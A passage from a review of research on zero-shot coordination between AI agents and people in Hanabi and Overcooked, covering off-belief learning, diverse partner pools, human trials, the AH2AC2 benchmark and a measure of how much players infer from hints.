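*Off-Team Learning* traces part of the problem to the belief model, which learns from games played by agents at one level but is then used in positions that agents at the next level reach. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where agents score more than 20 points in long games but the belief model has trained only on games between random players, who score almost nothing.

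To make the effect visible, Cui and colleagues used a harder Hanabi with two lives and removed the check that rejects impossible hands. The belief model then produced a possible hand only about 83 percent of the time. After they also trained the model on positions reached by the next level, it did so more than 99.5 percent of the time, and the cross-play score of level 1 rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

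The same paper also has each level play some of its training games with the levels directly above and below it. Off-belief learning allows this because it reinterprets the partner's past moves anyway, so the agent does not pick up the partner's private signals. These are the cross-play scores in ordinary two-player Hanabi:

| Level | Original method | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.61 |
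| 2 | 23.75 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.30 |

The original method peaks at level 3 and then slips, while the changed version continues to improve.

Cui and colleagues then trained an agent partly on 3,200 games played by Clone Bot. Its score with Clone Bot rose from 16.19 to 16.64, and it caused 29 percent fewer losses from running out of lives. The improvement is small, probably because the training made the agent familiar with positions from Clone Bot's games but did not teach it what Clone Bot's hints mean.

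### Competition from simpler training

*Off-Team Learning* reported a two-player cross-play score of 24.30, which was the record until PPO with a strong entropy bonus beat it. Forkel and colleagues also trained their own version of off-belief learning up to level 6 and again got 24.30. With three players, off-belief learning reached 24.47 and PPO reached 24.55. One off-belief run took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor, and one two-player PPO run took more than 40.

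The same researchers found a case that the entropy bonus cannot solve. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, either player can leave for 1 point. When removing the barrier costs 3, agents trained with a strong bonus remove it in every run. When it costs 8, removing it is still the best choice for strangers, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points, but no strength of the bonus leads to it. A weak bonus lets the pair settle on a private code for the light, while a strong one makes Bob choose so randomly, even when he sees the pet, that Alice does better to leave. Off-belief learning should still find the solution, because it assumes Bob's future moves come from a policy that guesses correctly when it sees the pet.

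Muglich and colleagues question whether an agent needs to avoid conventions. They point out that an off-belief agent's success depends on how closely its base policy resembles its eventual partner's. They instead trained a belief model on the games of several SAD agents with different private conventions. On an agent left out of that training, the model predicted hidden cards almost as well as one trained on that agent. A player trained with six SAD agents averaged 10.29 points with seven others it had not trained with, and 12.36 when it could also use the belief model.

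## Does training with many different partners prepare an agent for people?

An agent can also prepare for strangers by training with many partners, so that it learns to recognise several conventions and follow whichever one its partner uses. In trials with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with a varied pool of partners did better than self-play agents. In a trial with 114 people, they also did better than an agent trained with a model of human play. But it is hard to build a pool that covers the ways people behave, and the kitchens in these trials demand less coordination than their designers intended.

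### The kitchens and the first trial

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have no hidden information to signal, but they must divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

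There are five layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a separate area that suits a different job.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so one must pass onions and dishes to the other.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around.

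For each layout, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and split them in half. They trained one model on each half by behavioural cloning. One clone became a training partner, and the other stood in for a human in tests. The learning agent began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the training clone. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another by population-based training, in which a small group of agents play with each other and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

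The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match a clone trained only to imitate people, while the agent trained with the clone did much better.

The human trial had 60 participants, each paired with one type of agent on all five layouts. The clone-trained agent scored highest on three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other two agents on the rest. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training) but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits during a game and worked around them, which the proxy could not do.

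The self-play agents had rigid habits. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if their partner would walk in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots.

The clone may have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to a wider range of positions during training, rather than because it resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way still failed. Later work makes the explanation more plausible.

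### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed, uses no human games. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting weights. Save each agent at three points: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
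2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to get the highest average score with them. If ρ₁ to ρ₉₆ are the partners, the objective is max over π of (1/96) Σ J(π, ρₖ).

The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players without extra training. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, so it can adjust to what a partner did earlier in the game.

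Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and earned 10 cents per soup. After every two games, they chose which partner they preferred. Pairs with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than pairs with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, or a clone-trained agent (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

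The agent coped with things people do but self-play agents rarely do, such as standing still. It also split its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

Most of the gain came from the weaker partners. With a human proxy, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while an agent trained only with the 32 fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. Leaving out the earlier versions also significantly lowered scores with people. Adding more runs helped less. The score with the proxy rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. The agent may therefore have learned mainly to work around slow or idle partners, and less to recognise different conventions.

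### Why a pool can miss what people do

The score can level off as the pool grows even if the pool lacks some conventions, because new runs may repeat the ones it already has. If one run in 50 settles on a particular convention, a pool of 32 runs has about a 52 percent chance (0.98³²) of missing it. If the convention appears once, it accounts for only one training game in 32, so the agent loses little by ignoring it. The five Rainbow agents that Canaan and colleagues trained in Hanabi would have made a pool with essentially one convention.

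People may also play in ways that no agent trained for the highest score would. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every agent in the pool makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. Training with more random seeds would not help, because the agents in the pool already do very well at the game as its reward defines it.

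An easy way to vary a partner is to replace some of its moves. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues ran normal training of SAD agents for 400 rounds, then replaced 20 percent of the partner's moves with random legal ones for another 100. The agents' average score with partners from two other self-play methods rose from 11.32 to 13.19. Random replacements worked better than using the partner's second-choice or worst move. They expose the agent to unfamiliar positions but do not teach it another complete convention.

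To get new conventions, researchers add a reward for diversity. The simplest version rewards agents for choosing different actions in the same situation. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that agents can easily earn this reward through trivial differences. Two cooks may divide the work in the same way and differ only in their route to the pot. They would count as different even though either could replace the other without lowering the score.

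### Rewarding incompatible partners

The method that Sarkar and colleagues propose, CoMeDi, instead treats two conventions as different if agents that follow them play badly together. It builds the pool one agent at a time. Let πₙ be the new agent and π* the existing member of the pool that plays best with it. If the final agent meets someone who plays like πₙ, the best existing response scores J(πₙ, π*). Once πₙ joins the pool, the best response scores at least J(πₙ, πₙ). Let p(πₙ) be the probability of meeting such a person. The average gain is then at least

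p(πₙ) · [J(πₙ, πₙ) − J(πₙ, π*)]

In the driving game, suppose the first agent keeps left. A second agent adds 1 − 1 = 0 if it also keeps left and 1 − 0 = 1 if it keeps right. Training to maximize this difference therefore leads the second agent to keep right, the missing convention.

However, an agent can also make J(πₙ, π*) small by sabotage. Suppose a cook starts each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook picks the plate up, and the two then work normally. Any other partner leaves it there, and the cook does nothing for the rest of the game. This "handshake" barely lowers the self-play score but makes cross-play scores collapse, even though the cook and its partner may otherwise work in the same way. No person plays like this, so p(πₙ) is close to zero and the agent adds almost nothing to the pool. The training objective leaves p(πₙ) out because nobody knows its value.

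CoMeDi therefore adds a third term and maximizes

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*) + β J_M(πₙ, π*)

The weights α and β are positive, and J_M is the score in what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. The program first mixes moves from self-play and cross-play for a random number of steps. These moves don't count toward the score. It then switches to self-play without warning and rewards the agent for cooperating from that point on. The agent can no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage will be rewarded for the rest of the game, so it does better to keep cooperating.

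They tested this in a small game where two players on a line of five spots score by landing on the same spot and lose heavily if either steps off the end. Without mixed-play, the second agent stepped off in 16 percent of its games with the first. With β = 0.5 it never did, and it scored perfectly with its own copy. With β = 1 it copied the first agent's moves in 24 percent of games, so too much mixed-play removes the diversity.

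Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating every convention in the pool, and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 for self-play. People playing with an expert human partner averaged 3.25.

Of the 25 players, 20 most often followed the first convention in the pool, the one that plain self-play had found. This count comes from games with the CoMeDi agent, so some players may have been adapting to its style. The self-play agent had the lowest score, so learning the most common convention was evidently not enough, and the agent also had to cope when people departed from it.

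Mixed-play does not always prevent sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room scored 220 with their own partners and 2 in cross-play. Videos showed them standing in front of the plates so their partner could not finish a dish.

Lauffer and colleagues require every agent in the pool to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Blocking the plates fails this test because it would not earn the most points with any partner. In training, each agent tries only to score well with a partner called a manipulator, which learns to steer the agent toward a convention that clashes with the other agents' conventions. With this rule, agents in Cramped Room scored 240 both with their own partners and in cross-play. The earlier methods' low cross-play scores had come from sabotage,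 since the layout offers almost no conventions that truly conflict.

### How much coordination the kitchens require

The older layouts may test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar positions more than whether it can coordinate. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents in the usual way. They then trained ten more that began their games in positions taken from games between mismatched agents. These agents still played only with their own copies, so they could not learn a convention from another partner. The table gives the average scores:

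| Layout | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts show no gap even with ordinary self-play. The varied starts nearly close the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halve it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, perhaps because agents still disagree about which way to walk. The ten agents also drew their starting positions from a shared collection, which separate teams would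 not have.

A good cross-play score in these kitchens does not guarantee success with people. Gessler and colleagues played with agents that Carroll's group had put online. When they left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

The old layouts also have only one recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that this leaves a cook uncertain only about where its partner will move. The paper instead uses a version of Counter Circuit with three recipes and a limited view, so a cook must infer its partner's recipe from the pot and the ingredient the partner fetches.

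If unfamiliar positions are the main problem, an agent could train in many kitchens with a single partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested the experiment in 2019. A habit such as "always use the top pot" fails when the pots move, so the agent has to learn more general ways of working through self-play. In a trial with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it the best teammate of the agents tested.

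### Larger pools and partners that adapt

Hanabi depends much more on conventions, so a pool probably needs more variety there. Training a separate network for every partner takes a lot of computation. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduce it with a method called ScaPT, in which all the partners share most of one network and each has a small output section of its own. An extra training term lowers the value a section gives to the moves that other sections choose, which pushes the partners to play differently. Without this term, the partners soon made the same move in almost every situation.

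Hui and colleagues tested the resulting agents with 40 self-play agents they had not trained with. In five-player Hanabi, the average score rose from 6.18 with two partners in the training pool to 11.35 with five and 11.39 with eight. It then fell to 9.10 with 15, possibly because a shared network cannot hold 15 different, competent policies. With two players and a pool of five, ScaPT averaged 15.95 and an earlier diversity method 15.64, a difference well within the margin of error.

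All of these pools teach an agent to follow, because the partners never change their conventions. People do change theirs, as the first Overcooked trial showed. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all:

1. Train a pool of self-play agents and put their cross-play scores in a matrix.
2. Group agents whose rows are similar, and treat each group as a convention. For two left-drivers and two right-drivers, the rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) twice and (0, 0, 1, 1) twice, which gives two groups.
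3. Pick several conventions at random, but not all of them, and train an agent to play well with partners from those groups. Repeat this with other selections.
4. Train the final agent with both the original pool and the adaptable agents.

The final agent learns to test whether its partner can do better. Suppose a partner starts a 20-round game with a convention worth 1 point a round, although another is worth 2. An agent that follows the partner earns 20 points. An agent that insists on the better convention for four rounds earns nothing in those rounds, then earns 32 points if the partner switches or 16 if the agent has to give in. Insisting gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner can switch is more than one in four.

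These are average scores on a normalized scale, in versions of three tasks where every convention has a different value:

| Task | One-convention partners: fictitious co-play | One-convention partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
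| Sharing tools to build an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Fictitious co-play does especially badly with adaptable partners in the building task, where both agents tend to wait for the other to commit. CoMeDi came closest in the first task, with 48.1. ConventionPlay must be given the number of conventions in advance, and these tasks have only a few conventions. Sriraman and colleagues used only simulated partners, so they did not test whether people accept being steered.

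### Human data or generated partners?

Human trials in Overcooked favour training with a diverse set of generated partners. The clearest evidence comes from Strouse and colleagues, who had the same people play with an agent trained this way, without human data, and with one trained with a model that imitated human players. People delivered more soups with the first agent. It also did better with a human proxy, although the second agent had trained with a similar model.

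However, the human model in that comparison was weak. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per layout and used half of the data for the clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games per layout. A better model of people might have narrowed the gap. Both groups suggest combining the two sources of training partners, for example by adding several human models to a generated pool.

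The result also may not carry over to games that depend on conventions. Generated partners put an agent in many unusual positions, and learning to cope with those helps a lot in Overcooked. In Hanabi, an agent has to know what people mean by a hint. Scores with the 40 self-play agents that Hui and colleagues used as test partners are a poor guide to whether it does. Off-belief agents averaged 3.80 with those partners and Other-Play agents averaged 13.48, but off-belief agents scored higher with Clone Bot, which imitates human games.

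## How do Hanabi agents play with people, and what do people do differently?

Few studies have tested Hanabi agents with people, and their results only partly match the scores that agents reach with other programs. An agent designed for unfamiliar partners did better with people than a self-play agent, but people sometimes preferred partners that did not raise their score. In recorded games, the cards that experienced human pairs play would fail 31 percent of the time if the players relied on grounded information alone. They fail only 5 percent of the time, apparently because the players infer far more from a hint than its literal content, which many agents do not.

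### Twenty players from a board game club

After their Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues ran a trial with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, and knew nothing about how either worked. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with the Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent.

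People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85 percent. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three, with two ties (p = 0.004).

These averages use partial scoring. Under strict scoring, only 15 percent of the self-play agent's games would have counted, so its average would have been at most 3.75. The Other-Play agent's would have been at most 13.75.

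The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starts, but averaged less than half that with the club members.

### Similar scores, different opinions

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, pointed out that the club trial gave each person only one game per agent and ignored how experienced the players were. They also objected that the trial used only two decks, but this seems to be a misreading, since Hu and colleagues compared the agents on 20.

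In a trial by Siu and colleagues, 29 participants each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written bot with the best self-play score, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

Neither expectation held. The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). The agents could still differ moderately, because results varied so much that a study of 29 people could easily have missed such a difference. One participant's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

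Participants' opinions were much clearer. After all six games, they answered eight questions comparing the agents. They favoured SmartBot on seven, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better, and showed no clear preference on the eighth, about mental effort. One participant scored 70 points in total with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

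The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced and the ten novices rated SmartBot about the same, but the experienced players gave the Other-Play agent lower marks than the novices did. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people reported low mental effort with the Other-Play agent because they had given up on cooperating with it.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. They also note that Other-Play's assumption about partners doesn't fit people, who often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

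SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, which may explain its appeal to people even though it does badly with many other programs.

### What predicts how people rate an agent

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, then looked for measurements that would predict people's opinions of AI teammates without a human trial. They chose eight agents: SmartBot, another hand-written bot, a bot that moves at random, an Other-Play agent, an agent trained with varied partners, and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4. Each of 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. They then rated each agent on qualities such as teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the answers to get one teamwork rating.

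The table shows how strongly several measurements correlate with that rating, excluding the random bot. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Final score with people | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Average score with all the other programs | 0.05 |
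| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| How strongly a player's move depends on its partner's last one | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it should know is playable | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings, and the correlation of 0.05 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Including the random bot raises the correlation to 0.35 for the final score and 0.45 for the self-play score, but mainly because people dislike a partner that plays at random.

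Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other AI predict people's ratings better than its scores with people do, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 0.23 and 0.20 is small, and the 0.23 excludes the hand-written bots because they have no training method. Most of the measurements have only one value per agent, so their correlations rest on at most seven agents, which differ in many other ways.

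The Other-Play agent and the one trained with varied partners had the best average scores with other programs, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, but people rated both low. The off-belief agents were among the best rated, so people do not simply prefer hand-written bots. Unlike in the earlier trial, SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, perhaps because the earlier trial had a larger share of experienced players.

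Participants could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card would not fit. Such plays make up only about 1 percent of the moves these agents make with other programs. A few obvious mistakes may therefore lower people's opinion of an agent even if those mistakes lose few points.

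Ratings also depend on the questionnaire. To develop more standard questionnaires, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws partly on a study in which 94 people each played Hanabi with another person, with the hand-written bot Piers, and with a Rainbow agent that had trained with Piers.

### An agent trained with a model of one person

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest for Hanabi agents that would play with unfamiliar people. Twenty-one people each played two games with each of seven agents. The winner, Cyclone, averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes how Cyclone worked.

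Cyclone chooses moves using only 12 weighted factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or safe to discard. Suppose playing a playable card has weight 1 and making a safe discard has weight 0.1. If a card is certainly safe to discard and has a 50 percent chance of being playable, discarding it is worth 0.1 and playing it is worth 0.5, so Cyclone plays it.

Kantack first adjusted the weights to reproduce 376 of his own decisions, and the best version matched 64 percent of them. He then adjusted the weights of a second version to score as highly as possible with the first, and entered the second version in the contest.

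An agent can do well with people by compensating for their habits rather than simply copying them. The second version avoided pointing to a single card unless that card was playable. The model of Kantack was less strict about this, so the second version was less confident than a self-play version that a card its partner had singled out would be playable. It also discarded more, which probably left its partner more turns for other moves.

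### How the AH2AC2 challenge imitates people

Human trials are slow and hard to repeat, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, or AH2AC2, provides human proxies as standard test partners. Its designers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They built the proxies in two steps:

1. Train a neural network by behavioural cloning to predict the move a person made from what that player had seen.
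2. Continue training the network by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone.

The second step minimizes

(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the usual self-play training loss, which falls as the agent learns to score higher, and D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities depart from the clone's. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this would be ordinary self-play that merely started from the clone, and the researchers found that leaving out the penalty made the agents weak, hard for people to play with, or both.

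The second step makes up for a clone's poor play in positions missing from the human games. Two-player clones lost all their lives in 11 and 18 percent of games with their own copies, while the proxies built from them did so in 0.1 percent or less. The three-player clones did so in 66 to 76 percent of games, and their proxies in less than 1 percent.

The proxies also still played like people. In two-player games they predicted the exact human move 63 percent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones did. They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

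To discourage researchers from fitting agents to the proxies, the designers keep the proxies on their own server and allow one run of 1,000 games per registered entry. They also released only 3,079 of the human games for training. These are the strict scores they published with the challenge:

| Agent | Two players: average | Two players: median | Three players: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – |
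| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Self-play (PPO) | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given only the game state | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

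All the agents that learned from human games had only the small released set of those games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played 100 games per test instead of 1,000.

Off-belief learning scores within 2 points of the proxies without using human games. This is well above its score with Clone Bot, which suggests that much of the shortfall with Clone Bot came from that bot's own mistakes. The proxies and Clone Bot also imitate players from different websites, which may explain part of the difference.

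Other-Play's average score is 5 points below its median, which suggests that its games with the proxies either go well or end when the third life is lost. Fictitious co-play, which did well with people in Overcooked, does little better than Other-Play here.

Cooperating with people is also different from playing like them. The challenge includes a test of how well an agent predicts human moves, where a lower error is better. The best response to a clone had an error of 10.82, compared with 0.86 for the clone and about 3 for guessing evenly among the game's 20 moves. But the best response scored 19.41 with the proxies, while the clone scored 2.12.

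The designers have not yet checked the proxies by having people play with them, so a high score in the challenge still needs to be confirmed in a human trial. Kantack's contest gives reason for caution because the off-belief agent there averaged only about 12.5 points with live players, although its training level and the way the contest counted lost games may have differed.

### Measuring what people infer from hints

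A score shows that two players misunderstand each other but not what either of them inferred. Fukushima and colleagues therefore compare how often a player's cards fail with how often they would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. The difference is the convention gap:

convention gap = average failure probability from literal information − observed failure rate

The literal failure probability is based on every card the player can see and the hints the player has received, including what those hints rule out about other cards. It ignores why the partner gave a hint. Suppose five played cards have literal failure probabilities of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 percent, and one of them fails. The average probability is 40 percent and the observed failure rate is 20 percent, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

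Here is how the literal probability works for one card. Hints have established that the card is red or blue and its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. For simplicity, no hint has given information about the player's other cards.

There are two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. Subtracting the copies on the table and in view leaves these unseen copies:

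| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit, so it fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If people fail less often than that when they play cards like this, the gap is positive.

In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, Ben's green card had a 7 in 9 chance of failing based on grounded information alone. If Ana says "green" only for playable cards and Ben always plays them, those plays never fail, so the gap between the grounded and actual failure rates is about 78 percentage points.

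### When the gap is zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. Every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what each move visibly does, such as which cards a hint points to.
3. The player acts only on what happened in the game, without other information such as chat messages or a deck seen before.

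The proof resembles the earlier argument that a random partner's moves add nothing to grounded information. Under the three conditions, all the decks that fit what the player has seen start out equally likely, and nothing that happens in the game makes one more likely than another. The literal calculation assumes this, so its failure probability is correct.

A partner who picks one of Ben's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the second condition, because the chance of hearing "green" then depends only on how many cards the hint touches, which Ben can see. A partner who hints only playable cards does not meet it.

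Even when a partner chooses at random among all legal hints, a hint conveys slightly more than its literal information. Hints must match at least one card, so a hand with many different colours and ranks allows more hints and makes each one less likely. In simulations this produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points. Off-belief learning starts from such a partner, so even its level 1 does not use purely literal information. When simulated partners met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

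If the first and third conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content, but it does not show that the player understood that information. A gap of zero does not show that the partner conveyed nothing, because an agent that plays only cards certain to fit always has a gap of zero.

### Gaps for people, bots and off-belief agents

Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap in three kinds of two-player games. They took 425 games between people from hanab.live, and games between people and AI from an experiment with 228 participants that Markus Eger and colleagues published in 2017. The third kind was simulated games between hand-written bots. They also ran off-belief agents at five levels, each paired with a copy of itself.

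| Players | Failures predicted from literal information | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Hand-written bots | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
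| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The bots rarely take risks. In 82 percent of their plays, the card was certain to fit. Bots at higher off-belief levels appear to take more risk, but from level 2 onwards they fail less than half as often as those at level 1.

In human pairs, most of the gap between literal and actual failure rates comes from cards that only one hint had pointed to, which made up 65 percent of plays. If the hints are taken literally, those cards had a 41 percent chance of failing, but only 5.5 percent failed. People also passed over cards that looked safer. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal failure probability, 15.6 percent of plays would have failed, about three times as many as with the cards they chose.

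The games with AI partners show what happens when the partner does not read hints this way. Eger's experiment used three bots, picking one at random for each game. Intentional chooses hints to get the person to take a particular action. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as prompts for particular actions. Outer gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will interpret them.

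| AI partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same apparent risks with all three bots. When they played a card right after a hint, it failed 31 percent of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8 percent if it came from either of the others. They seem to have read Outer's hints as "play this" when the hints didn't mean that. The same difference appeared between games that the same person played with different bots. Half of the participants played no more than two games, so they had little chance to learn what Outer's hints meant.

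The contrast was similar for cards that no hint had touched. Human pairs rarely played these cards, and when they did, they failed 22 percent of the time, against a literal prediction of 69 percent. People with AI partners failed 84 percent of the time, against a prediction of 72 percent, so whatever they inferred about the cards led them to do worse than the literal odds.

### Hints that point to one card and mean another

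The off-belief agents' gap is close to the human gap, so their conventions might be nearly the same as people's. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tested this in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* by comparing the gap in each type of situation.

In the most common one, a player plays a card immediately after getting a colour hint about it. The gap there was +40.9 points for humans and +40.3 for level 5. Much like Ana and Ben, both treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable.

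The largest difference appeared when a player responded to a hint by playing a card the hint had not touched. After colour hints, the gap was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, it was +41.1 for people and +10.3 for level 5. People made such plays about 4 percent of the time, and level 5 about 0.5 percent.

Players call one such convention a finesse. Suppose every stack is at 1, so no 3 can be played yet, and Ana points to one of Ben's cards and says "3". If both players understand the hint as a request to play, Ben can conclude that he already holds the 2 that comes before it. A further agreement tells him which of his cards it is, such as the newest one without a hint. He plays that card, although he has received no hint about it. In the human games, 193 plays followed this general pattern after a colour hint. Based only on the literal content of the hints,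 those cards would have been expected to fail 69.6 percent of the time, but they failed 5.7 percent of the time.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the off-belief method may be unable to produce this convention. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to refer to another, the next level has no reason to read it that way. This explanation is an interpretation, but adding levels did not seem to help, and people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2 on the conventions they share with the agents.

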